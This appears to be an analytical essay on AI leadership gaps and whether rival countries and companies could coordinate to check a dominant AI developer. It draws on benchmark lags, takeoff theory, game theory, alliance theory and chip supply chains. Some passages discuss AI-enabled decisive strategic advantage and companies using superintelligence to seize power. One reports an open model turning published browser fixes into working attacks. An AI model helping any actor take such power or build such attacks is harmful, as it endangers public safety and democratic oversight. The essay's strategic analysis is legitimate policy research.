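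Both figures are short by earlier standards. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open one, though it did not fully catch up.

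The lag depends heavily on the test. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model at the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it performed about as well overall as a closed model from the previous December. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested it on cyberattack tasks of different lengths. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The last column below converts each lag into a ratio, assuming steady doubling every four months.

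| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag in months | Leader's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Cyber capability (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Longer cyber operations (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3.4 |

Three such followers would outweigh the leader on every row except the last if they pooled their resources without loss, but would fall short on every row if pooling lost half of those resources.

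It is also unclear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. AISI found a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months for the later GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Part of the disagreement may come from timing, because a lag is shortest on the day a follower releases a strong model and grows each time the leader releases another.

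Public tests tend to make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on that test, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. Both models scored 95 per cent or more on competition mathematics, where the questions were too easy to separate them.

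*How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate it, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly. If the factor of two is right, a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight, and the ratio nearly four.

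These lags also measure only how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Followers need to know how long they will take to reach the leader's current level. In yaroslavvb's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time had already scored 60. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, and followers moving at the same pace would need about as long, which is twice the measured lag.

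The lead is much shorter among the top American companies. On Epoch AI's scores, Google took first place from OpenAI for about three weeks (18 November to 11 December 2025) and again for two weeks (19 February to 5 March 2026), and OpenAI regained it each time. These changes may be partly noise, because the scores are uncertain by several points and some of the winning margins were under one point. Google and OpenAI are close enough to check each other, but both are American, so their rivalry gives China little reassurance.

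Measuring the lead in months leaves out how much computing power each side has. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which is more speculative, is eleven times higher. Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. A follower can thus nearly match the quality of a leader's model with a fraction of the computing power used to train it. But a developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies, and in a conflict the number of copies may matter as much as their quality.

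### Is progress speeding itself up?

The ratio depends on the doubling time *d* as much as on the lead. One common measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in March 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent part of that period. With a four-month lead, a seven-month doubling time gives a ratio of 1.49 and a four-month doubling time gives 2. Three followers who lose half their strength would be level with the leader in the first case and clearly behind in the second.

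But a system that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as powerful. Other scales have the same problem. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so 120 points double them. Doubling the odds matters much more on a task that models usually fail than on one they nearly always solve.

Growth follows the 1/τ curve only if each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. Such a runaway should make Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models curve upwards, but up to spring 2026 they rose in a nearly straight line. They gained about eight points in the six months from o3-mini (141.6, January 2025) to GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025), and about eight more in the eight and a half months to GPT-5.5 (158.2, April 2026). The comparison is rough, because o3-mini was a small model and each score has a wide margin of error.

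A straight line is weaker evidence about the future. On the 1/τ curve, capability still takes a year to double when the runaway point is two years away. It grows by a third in the first six months of that year, by half in the next six, and then doubles in the six after that. With noisy tests, outsiders might not recognise the bend until the final year.

AI companies also publish their own estimates of how much coding or research their systems do. These estimates describe the process that would have to accelerate in a runaway, but they measure AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research as a whole would go only a third faster. If AI did half, it would go twice as fast, and at nine tenths, ten times as fast. A laboratory can therefore report large gains in AI's share for years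 before its research speeds up dramatically, and then get most of the speedup when people hand over the last few tasks.

People inside the process can also misjudge it. In a METR experiment in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers got even the direction of the effect wrong, which is a good reason to prefer timed experiments to a laboratory's own impression of how much the tools help.

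Two obstacles make a self-sustaining speed-up harder. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so a better AI has to work on harder problems than its predecessor did. Most ideas in AI also need testing on large numbers of chips, and AI software cannot produce more chips by itself. Each doubling will take less time than the last only if the gains from better AI outweigh both obstacles.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

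Nearly every published estimate of the lag between developers compares release dates, but developers have their models before they release them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, outsiders comparing released models measured OpenAI's rivals against a system that OpenAI had already surpassed.

The true lead equals the measured lag plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the followers hold back theirs. If the measured lag is four months, the leader waits three months before a release, and the followers release at once, then the true lead is seven months. At a four-month doubling time, this raises the ratio of the leader to each follower from 2 to 3.4, so three followers who thought they jointly outweighed the leader are actually behind. The measured lag equals the true lead only if the followers wait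 as long as the leader does.

A leader may hold a model back to test its safety, to avoid the expense of offering it widely, or to use it for its own research. Some of these models appear in public records without a measurement. For example, Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score.

Even after a model is released, outsiders who can test only the public version can't fully measure its capabilities. That version declines some tasks the model could do, including dangerous ones that matter to a rival's security. To reduce such refusals, CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off.

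Withholding a model can also lengthen the lead. Followers learn from the models they can use, commonly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A leader that stops releasing its best systems keeps followers from learning from them and hides its own progress. Followers then have to judge that progress from indirect signs, such as chip purchases, electricity use or a company suddenly no longer publishing its research. This secrecy also makes it hard to check whether anyone is keeping to an agreed pace.

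### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. The American lead in those four years was infinite by any ratio of nuclear capability.

The United States had very few atomic bombs. By a standard historical count it had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in parts, and a large team needed about two days to assemble one. In early 1948 only around 30 aircraft could carry them. President Truman did not learn how small the stockpile was until April 1947.

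Soviet leaders behaved as if they had little to fear. American officials had hoped the bomb would make them more accommodating at the postwar conferences, but it didn't. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American offer to place atomic energy under international control, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and he relied on an airlift to supply the city.

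The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, although nobody can show that Stalin planned one. It did not give the United States an easy way to win a war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. Although the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, it had the larger army on the continent and could use it to threaten America's allies.

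Stalin set up a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, had already passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it closely. The design saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, much of it in occupied eastern Europe, and build reactors and processing plants, partly with prison labour.

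In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month. A leader can evidently overestimate its lead as easily as followers can underestimate it, and a leader that thinks it has four more years has less reason to use its advantage now.

By 1949 the United States had around 200 bombs and was building them faster, so its nuclear monopoly ended just as its arsenal was becoming formidable. An AI leader might face a similar delay if it had to build factories, drones or missiles to use its advantage. If it needed only software, as in a cyberattack, the delay could be much shorter, because it can copy a finished program at once.

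### Does a lead become dominance?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared historical gaps of this kind with the possible length of a takeoff. The runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. Some gaps were far shorter than the nuclear one. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union did, and put an astronaut into space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight.

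Whether a four-month lead lets the leader finish before anyone else begins depends on how long the takeoff lasts. It does if the takeoff lasts a week, but in a ten-year takeoff the followers begin after only a thirtieth of the leader's time has passed. Bostrom therefore expected a fast takeoff to produce a single winner and a slow one to produce several contenders. A takeoff lasting months could produce either outcome.

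Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country with a 30-year technological lead during or after the Industrial Revolution could probably have conquered the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough, and companies sometimes have leads of that size. No country got that far ahead in the nineteenth century because it is hard to keep a whole economy's technology secret. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating and banned the export of much of its machinery, but both got out anyway. A single company has fewer secrets to guard and needs to guard them for only a few years.

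The 30-year figure is doubtful. An army of 1939 sent back to 1910 would have better tanks and aircraft than anyone else, but the oil and steel industries of 1910 might not have been able to keep them moving. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo identifies a different flaw in his argument. He had claimed that the leader could keep its lead, but he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a developer needs ten times as many private ideas to stay three years ahead.

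He compares two developers to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This is the case where both developers keep all their discoveries to themselves, as the 1/τ example assumes. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks sharply.

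The outcome therefore depends on how much of its progress the leader makes in private. Suppose capability is proportional to the number of ideas a developer can use, and the followers have only the public ones. If 10 per cent of the leader's ideas are private, it is 1.11 times as capable as each follower. At 30 per cent it is 1.43 times as capable, and at two thirds it is 3 times as capable. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. By this arithmetic, its capability of 1.43 would be just below the 1.5 of three followers who lost half their strength in pooling, and far below the 3 of three who lost nothing.

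One objection to the correction is that dominance may depend on the lead in ideas, as it would in Shulman and Armstrong's picture of a rival many weapon generations behind. Kokotajlo accepts this possibility and calls his model rough. Another is that spying and leaking depend on people, who will not become ten times faster just because research does. Kokotajlo thinks this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but doesn't know whether it outweighs the shrinking lead.

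Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose picture of a slow takeoff he was using, disagreed more about companies than about states. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of a government through lobbying and political influence, so it wouldn't have to fight one.

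Ben Garfinkel also argues against the older case for a single winner in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020). He no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, and thought that powerful but narrow systems would probably become more general by degrees, giving the world time to notice and prepare before the first AGI arrives. If so, the first AGI would appear among many other capable machines. One participant objected that a fairly small jump might still be enough to put the first truly general system ahead of all the rest. Gradual progress does give followers more warning, but it does not by itself keep them close behind the leader, because a lead can widen slowly even when everyone can see it.

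Even a large lead in AI might not bring military dominance. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) explains why armed forces tend to expect too much of new weapons. Planners underestimate how long projects take and look for evidence that confirms their hopes. The American military's "can-do" culture and its stories of technology winning wars reinforce this. The services also compete for funding, which leads programme managers to overstate what their projects will achieve. All these pressures apply to AI, and AI companies have similar reasons to exaggerate. Lin's analysis is a reason to discount forecasts of dominance but not to reject them, because an estimate from a biased source can still be right.

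The opposing case includes several ways AI could bring dominance. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, summarises a strategy paper that lists advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse, decisive cyberweapons and things nobody has thought of yet. Dominance could also come through the economy, because if AI can do most jobs, the amount of computing a country can devote to running it will matter as much as the size of its workforce does now.

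How much superiority the leader needs depends on what it wants to do. The United States had good enough technology to overthrow the Taliban government in about two months in 2001, but not to rule the country, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 after twenty years of fighting. A leader that wanted to govern its rivals would face the same difficulty. One that only wanted to stop them from building advanced AI might need only the ability to wreck a few dozen data centres and to survive the rivals' retaliation.

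Followers can still do a lot of damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open model that trailed the frontier by 6 to 7 months in cyber capability, had turned newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker needs only one unpatched vulnerability, so a weaker AI can sometimes be used to hurt the owner of a stronger one. The leader's better systems may also find and fix vulnerabilities faster. If they learn to do this reliably, followers will lose this way of striking back while their other disadvantages grow.

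## Judging whether the rivals will act together

Followers who could still outweigh the leader, or at least hurt it badly, must each decide alone whether to act. They may all want the leader to be checked and still do nothing, because everyone enjoys the benefit while only those who act bear the burden.

### A joining game

Suppose that any two of three followers, A, B and C, can block the leader by acting together. A follower that joins loses 1 point, whether or not the block succeeds. If the block succeeds, every follower gains 3 points, including one that stayed out.

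| Number who join | Each joiner gets | Each non-joiner gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −1 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 3 |
| Three | 2 | – |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no follower can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, A and B join. Either would drop from 2 to 0 by leaving, and C would drop from 3 to 2 by joining. In the other, nobody joins, and a follower that joined alone would lose 1 and achieve nothing. Joining by all three is not stable, because each would get 3 instead of 2 by leaving.

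The followers get 7 in total when two of them join and nothing when none do, so they all prefer a block to no block. But each would like to be the one that stays out, and while they wait for one another, nobody checks the leader. Britain, France and the Soviet Union waited for one another in this way in the 1930s.

Whether a follower should join depends on what it expects the other two to do. The block succeeds if at least two of the three followers join, so a follower's choice changes the outcome only if exactly one of the others joins. A successful block is worth 3 more to the follower than a failed one, and joining always subtracts 1, so it should join if it thinks the chance of changing the outcome is above one in three. If it thinks the others decide independently and are equally likely to join, it should join when it puts that likelihood between about 21 and 79 per cent. It therefore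 stays out both when it thinks the others are unlikely to join and when it thinks they are very likely to.

An agreement that binds nobody until two rivals have signed would remove the risk of joining alone, but each rival would still be tempted to stay out and let the other two sign.

### Paying a follower to stay out

Suppose the leader pays C to stay out. A and B can still block the leader without C, and in one respect the payment helps them, because neither can free-ride on the other two any more. But they no longer have a spare partner. Say A thinks that each of the others has a one-in-four chance of joining. While both are available, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that exactly one joins, which would make A decisive, so A joins. Once C has been paid to stay out, A's chance of being decisive falls to 25 per cent, and A stays out. If B reasons the same way, paying C alone is enough to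 stop the block.

If A and B are more confident than that, the leader has to buy off one of them as well as C. C will accept almost nothing if it was planning to stay out anyway. B would get 2 from a successful block, so it will want slightly more than 2. The leader can therefore prevent a block worth 7 to the followers by offering little more than 2.

The leader has to offer more to win over a follower if the followers can pay one another. A would give up to 2 to keep B in the bloc. C would give up to 3, if its deal with the leader bars it from joining the bloc but not from paying B to stay. The leader would then have to offer B more than 7. British subsidies to Austria and Prussia had this effect in the wars against Napoleon. An AI coalition would similarly benefit from a rich member willing to cover the others' losses, particularly if the leader can retaliate against them.

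### Who can find a partner

In the joining game, any two followers together are strong enough to hold back the leader. In practice, two are often not enough, and some followers are too weak to be worth having as partners. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) worked out which states can protect themselves through alliances, assuming that national leaders want both more resources and their countries' survival. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed the theory in a 1989 book, *The Balance of Power*. They call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. They distinguish this from resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others.

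In the simplest version, total resources are fixed, and a state's resources also measure its fighting strength. Any group with more than half of the total can defeat the others and divide their resources. No outside authority enforces agreements.

In an example with a total of 100, A has 40, B has 28, C has 24 and D has 8. Any two of A, B and C have a majority, so each of these three can offer another a way to win. D can't, because its help would bring A to only 48, B to 36 and C to 32. Any group that wins with D would also win without it. In the theory, A, B and C are essential and D is inessential. The others can eliminate D because none of them needs its help.

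Suppose A and B threaten C. C can invite B to attack A instead, since B and C together have 52. It can also give A 10 of its own units, which brings A to exactly 50, half the total. This removes A's reason to fight, because A could not have ended the war with more than 50. B would never accept a division of C's resources that left A with more than half, since A could then conquer B as well. After the transfer, A and the other three combined have 50 each, so neither side can defeat the other, and C survives with 14. D could not save itself this way, because its 8 units would bring A only to 48.

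The theory thus implies that essential states will survive, but not that they will keep their shares. This applies to a leader too. If B and C turned on A, A could survive by giving B 22 units. A small follower like D is safest in a larger bloc that acts as one, which is a reason for small countries to pool their resources.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, concluded only that there is at least one world in which a balance of power keeps every state sovereign, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Even small frictions matter in the example, because B and C's 52 beats the 48 of A and D only if B and C lose less than about 8 per cent of their strength in combining. B, C and D together could lose up to a third and still match A.

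### When resources grow at different rates

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that resources are fixed. If A's resources double every four months and everyone else's every eight, A goes from 40 per cent of the total to a majority in under five months, without anyone making a mistake or betraying an ally.

Unequal growth also makes C's best defence disastrous. If the leader holds exactly half of the resources and grows faster than the others, it gains a majority almost at once. Followers who foresee this should refuse to make such a concession and act while they still hold 60 of the 100 units. In their book, Ordeshook and colleagues therefore added growing resources and preventive war to the theory, along with the costs of war and the effects of geography.

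### Why followers doubt the leader's promises

A rising leader that is still weaker than its rivals combined can offer to share its gains later if they leave it alone. Everyone could be better off under this deal, because a fight destroys part of what they are fighting over. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows why the rivals may fight anyway, even when both sides know each other's strength exactly.

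Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of everything, and the leader has a 40 per cent chance of winning today but will have an 80 per cent chance next year. If the followers fight now, they can expect 60 per cent of the remaining four fifths, or 48 per cent of the original total, in every year that follows. The leader can expect 32 per cent. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split. But next year the leader could expect 64 per cent from a fight, so it would no longer settle for 50. The followers know this means they can count on at most 36 per cent from next year on, so if they care enough about the long run, they fight now.

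If a fight destroys a fraction *d* of the total and the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, sufficiently patient followers fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If fighting destroys a tenth, a rise of 12 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the rise has to exceed 25 points. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, and the followers let the leader overtake them. Followers facing a nuclear-armed leader may well be in this position.

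"Fighting" can take forms other than war. Powell finds the same logic in coups and in laws that politicians design so their successors cannot undo them. The logic applies whenever a party can use its power now, at some loss to itself, to secure a share that it would lose by waiting. A trade embargo against a leading AI country could be such a step.

The leader may also want things that make it stronger, such as chips, data or customers, so that each concession weakens the followers in the next round. Powell discusses a model of this by the political scientist James Fearon. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides never fight, because the leader can keep asking for the most its rival would give up to avoid a fight. The rival resists only when a single concession would shift power sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. So if AI progress is smooth, followers may concede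 a great deal without ever reaching a point where resistance seems worthwhile.

Powell's models have only two sides, so they leave out the problem of forming a coalition. But members of a coalition also have difficulty trusting one another's promises. If the strongest follower is likely to become the next leader, the others have no more reason to believe its promises than the current leader's.

A leader can partly avoid the problem by handing over, in advance, things it cannot take back. Chips, for example, keep working after the politics change, at least until they wear out or become obsolete, whereas access to a model can end the same day.

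### Other American companies

The American companies closest to the leader compete with it for profit, without needing an agreement, and the lead has changed hands often. A joint effort to hold one of them back would be harder to organise, partly because of competition law and partly because some of them gain from the leader's success. Amazon, for example, develops its own models but also has an $8 billion stake in Anthropic (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025), so it would lose money if other companies held Anthropic back.

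The United States government can restrain a leading company without any coalition. In June 2026, it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos model and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how far other countries depend on American decisions. The government's power over its own companies does not protect people abroad, since the June order took models away from foreigners without reducing the American lead.

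The government's power over the companies is also limited, because suppliers it relies on are hard to punish. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while the American military was using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal warns that companies that achieved superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power themselves. In that case the other American companies, and perhaps Washington, would want foreign partners. Until then they have good reasons to prefer an American leader to a Chinese one.

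### Chinese developers

China has the strongest motive to oppose a leading American AI developer and the most resources to do so. It also has less to lose than America's allies, because the United States already denies it some of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machinery. These restrictions slow China down, but they leave the United States with less that it can threaten to withhold.

Chinese developers already weaken the leader's hold on other countries by releasing open models. A government that runs a Chinese model on its own computers doesn't need to ask Washington for access. This requires no treaty, so it avoids the joining problem. But it doesn't slow the leader. American officials and companies accuse China of large-scale distillation from American models, which Beijing denies. If the accusation is true, Chinese developers benefit from the leader's progress as long as they can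 copy it, so they have less reason to stop it than it seems.

China is also essential to any coalition that hopes to match American computing power. Abecassis and colleagues give these totals for known computing clusters in October 2025. The totals are in H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

| | H100 equivalents | Relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 100% |
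| China | 231,000 | 21% |
| The other six G7 countries | 79,000 | 7% |
| China and the other six together | 310,000 | 29% |

By this measure the United States has far more than half, so under the theory of essential states the others have no protection. Even if China, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada formed an improbable alliance and pooled everything without loss, they would have less than a third of the American total. The comparison overstates the position of any single developer, because several rival companies share the American chips and followers have come close to leading models with much less computing power. But if Washington took control of all the American companies, the other countries would face roughly this imbalance.

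### A joint project for everyone else

Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers" to build advanced AI together. These are countries outside the United States and China that have significant talent, data and computing power but cannot sustain development at the frontier alone. The 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several people who work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

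They think such countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese systems lets the supplier copy its data, raise prices or cut off access. One that avoids these systems may fall behind economically and militarily. Building a national champion is expensive and duplicates its neighbours' efforts. Open models are cheap, but they trail the frontier, and their suppliers may stop releasing them as the models become more dangerous. The blueprint puts this lag at more than six months in one place and at three months for certain capabilities in another, so it is unclear how much a country would lose by relying on open models.

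The members of a joint project would share the fixed cost of training a model. The blueprint forecasts this cost for the world's most expensive projects.

| US$ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, including five "gigafactories" that are supposed to have at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. That money would buy about one leading cluster at the 2028 price. Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned capacity could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. Their plan relies on cleverer methods and a narrower focus rather than on matching American spending. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral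 as developers that came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

The notes to the blueprint contain large caveats. The figures are for one run or one cluster, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. They come from extending past growth rates, a method that Epoch AI itself describes as unreliable or significantly limited. Other forecasts are much higher. The head of Anthropic, for example, expected training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, compared with the blueprint's $1.1 billion. The plan also assumes that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. If the project began to threaten the American lead, members could lose access to these chips when they most needed them.

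On talent, the blueprint says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that members could call many of them home. The list comes from Google Scholar's "machine learning" label. The 87 include anyone born outside the two countries, even someone who has spent a whole career in California. The figure shows how many researchers have a tie to a possible member, not how many would move. Citations also accumulate over decades, so the list may miss the people who know how to train this year's models.

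The blueprint's guarantee of access for members solves part of the joining problem. In the game, C benefits from the block without paying. If only members can use the joint model, an outsider gets nothing, so all three want to join and the three-member coalition is stable. It is also stable for nobody to join, because a country that commits its money alone loses it. Any restraint the project placed on the leader would still benefit everyone, so members would have a stronger reason to pay for a model they can use than for restraining the leader.

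Speed may be the hardest problem. The blueprint cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents, but acknowledges that an AI project would need to move much faster. Airbus was founded in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the project would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would train people, build data centres and strengthen its members' bargaining position. These are good reasons for a government to pay for it, but a model that stays well behind would do little to restrain the leader.

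### The groups that exist

By autumn 2026, governments had formed two AI blocs, but neither unites the followers against the leader. The United States leads Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains and has China as its implicit target. China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founders include Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity to sell. It signed a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves the American chipmaker Nvidia, and Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

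Other countries are hedging in the same way. Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation but wants to belong to both groups. In September the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal for Nvidia's chips. The State Department has warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantially involved in rival initiatives. If Washington enforces this, countries that hedge could be excluded from Pax Silica. Until then, a country that both sides are courting has little reason to commit to either, and even less reason to join a third group that can offer it no chips.

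The closest thing to a coalition of followers was a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, that called for measures to control frontier AI models. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, but Britain did not. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as a promising sign of cooperation but also as "just a call to action". In the joining game, the signatories have said that they would like a block but have not given up the 1 that joining requires. Pooling was no further along in late October, when Winter-Levy listed it among the strategies that people recommend to governments.

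### What pulls middle powers towards the leader

American allies have reasons of their own not to act together against the United States. Japan works closely with it on security and advanced semiconductors. Japan's strongest possible partner against an American AI leader is China, the neighbour it most wants protection from. A Japanese academic quoted in Business Standard says Japan will still use cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk purposes. Britain and Germany have large economies and armed forces but no powerful frontier models of their own, and they need American chips and data centres.

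Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that a country's best strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap stays small, a country can manage with open models and needs no coalition. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and the motive to restrict access. A country's best option may then be to control a part of the supply chain that the United States cannot do without.

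A government that controls a vital input would rather trade it for access than risk it in a confrontation. That would be sensible for the country concerned, but it would not restrain the leader, because each government would be bargaining with Washington alone. A large gap makes a coalition necessary, but it also makes the leader's models more valuable as a bribe. The June cutoff reduced the value of that bribe by showing allies that Washington might withdraw access at any time, which gives them more reason to want a system they control themselves. But the government restored access afterwards, and each restoration makes it easier for allies to put off paying for an alternative.

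### Whether the rest of the world has a say

Some observers think all this matters little because the United States and China will decide how AI develops. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. Segal also describes the AI world as having two poles. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. Segal doubts that middle powers can become self-sufficient in AI, and thinks they will never catch up if advanced AI can rapidly improve itself.

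Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that although no middle power can match either giant alone, middle powers can preserve real freedom of choice by acting together. The two views are compatible if "a say" means different things in each. The computing figures support Segal on whether these countries can build a rival to the leader, but those countries may still be able to influence the terms on which the leader sells to them.

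PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the most practical proposal. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept safety tests and independent audits. This would cost far less than building a frontier model, and no member would need to trust another with its technology. It would work best with companies that need foreign revenue, and hardly at all with one that keeps its strongest systems for its own research. As in the joining game, each country would want to see the others sign first, because a country that set such conditions alone could lose access to the best models while its neighbours kept theirs.

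## Slowing the leader by denying inputs or threatening force

Followers who agree to act can refuse to sell the leader something it needs, or they can threaten to damage its AI projects. Refusing to sell is safer, and advanced chips are the obvious input to withhold. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But the computing power used to train those models varies by up to a thousandfold, so the correlation is weak evidence of what happens when a developer loses half its chips.

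### The chip supply chain

No country makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself. The last column below is a rough judgement of how soon new chips would stop arriving if a supplier cut the leader off.

| Step | Main suppliers | When a cut-off would bite |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | An American leader controls this step |
| Machines that print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands), with German optics and American light sources | Years, because factories keep the machines they have |
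| Light-sensitive chemicals | Japanese firms | Weeks to months, as stocks run out |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) | Months |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Months |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | China | Weeks to months |

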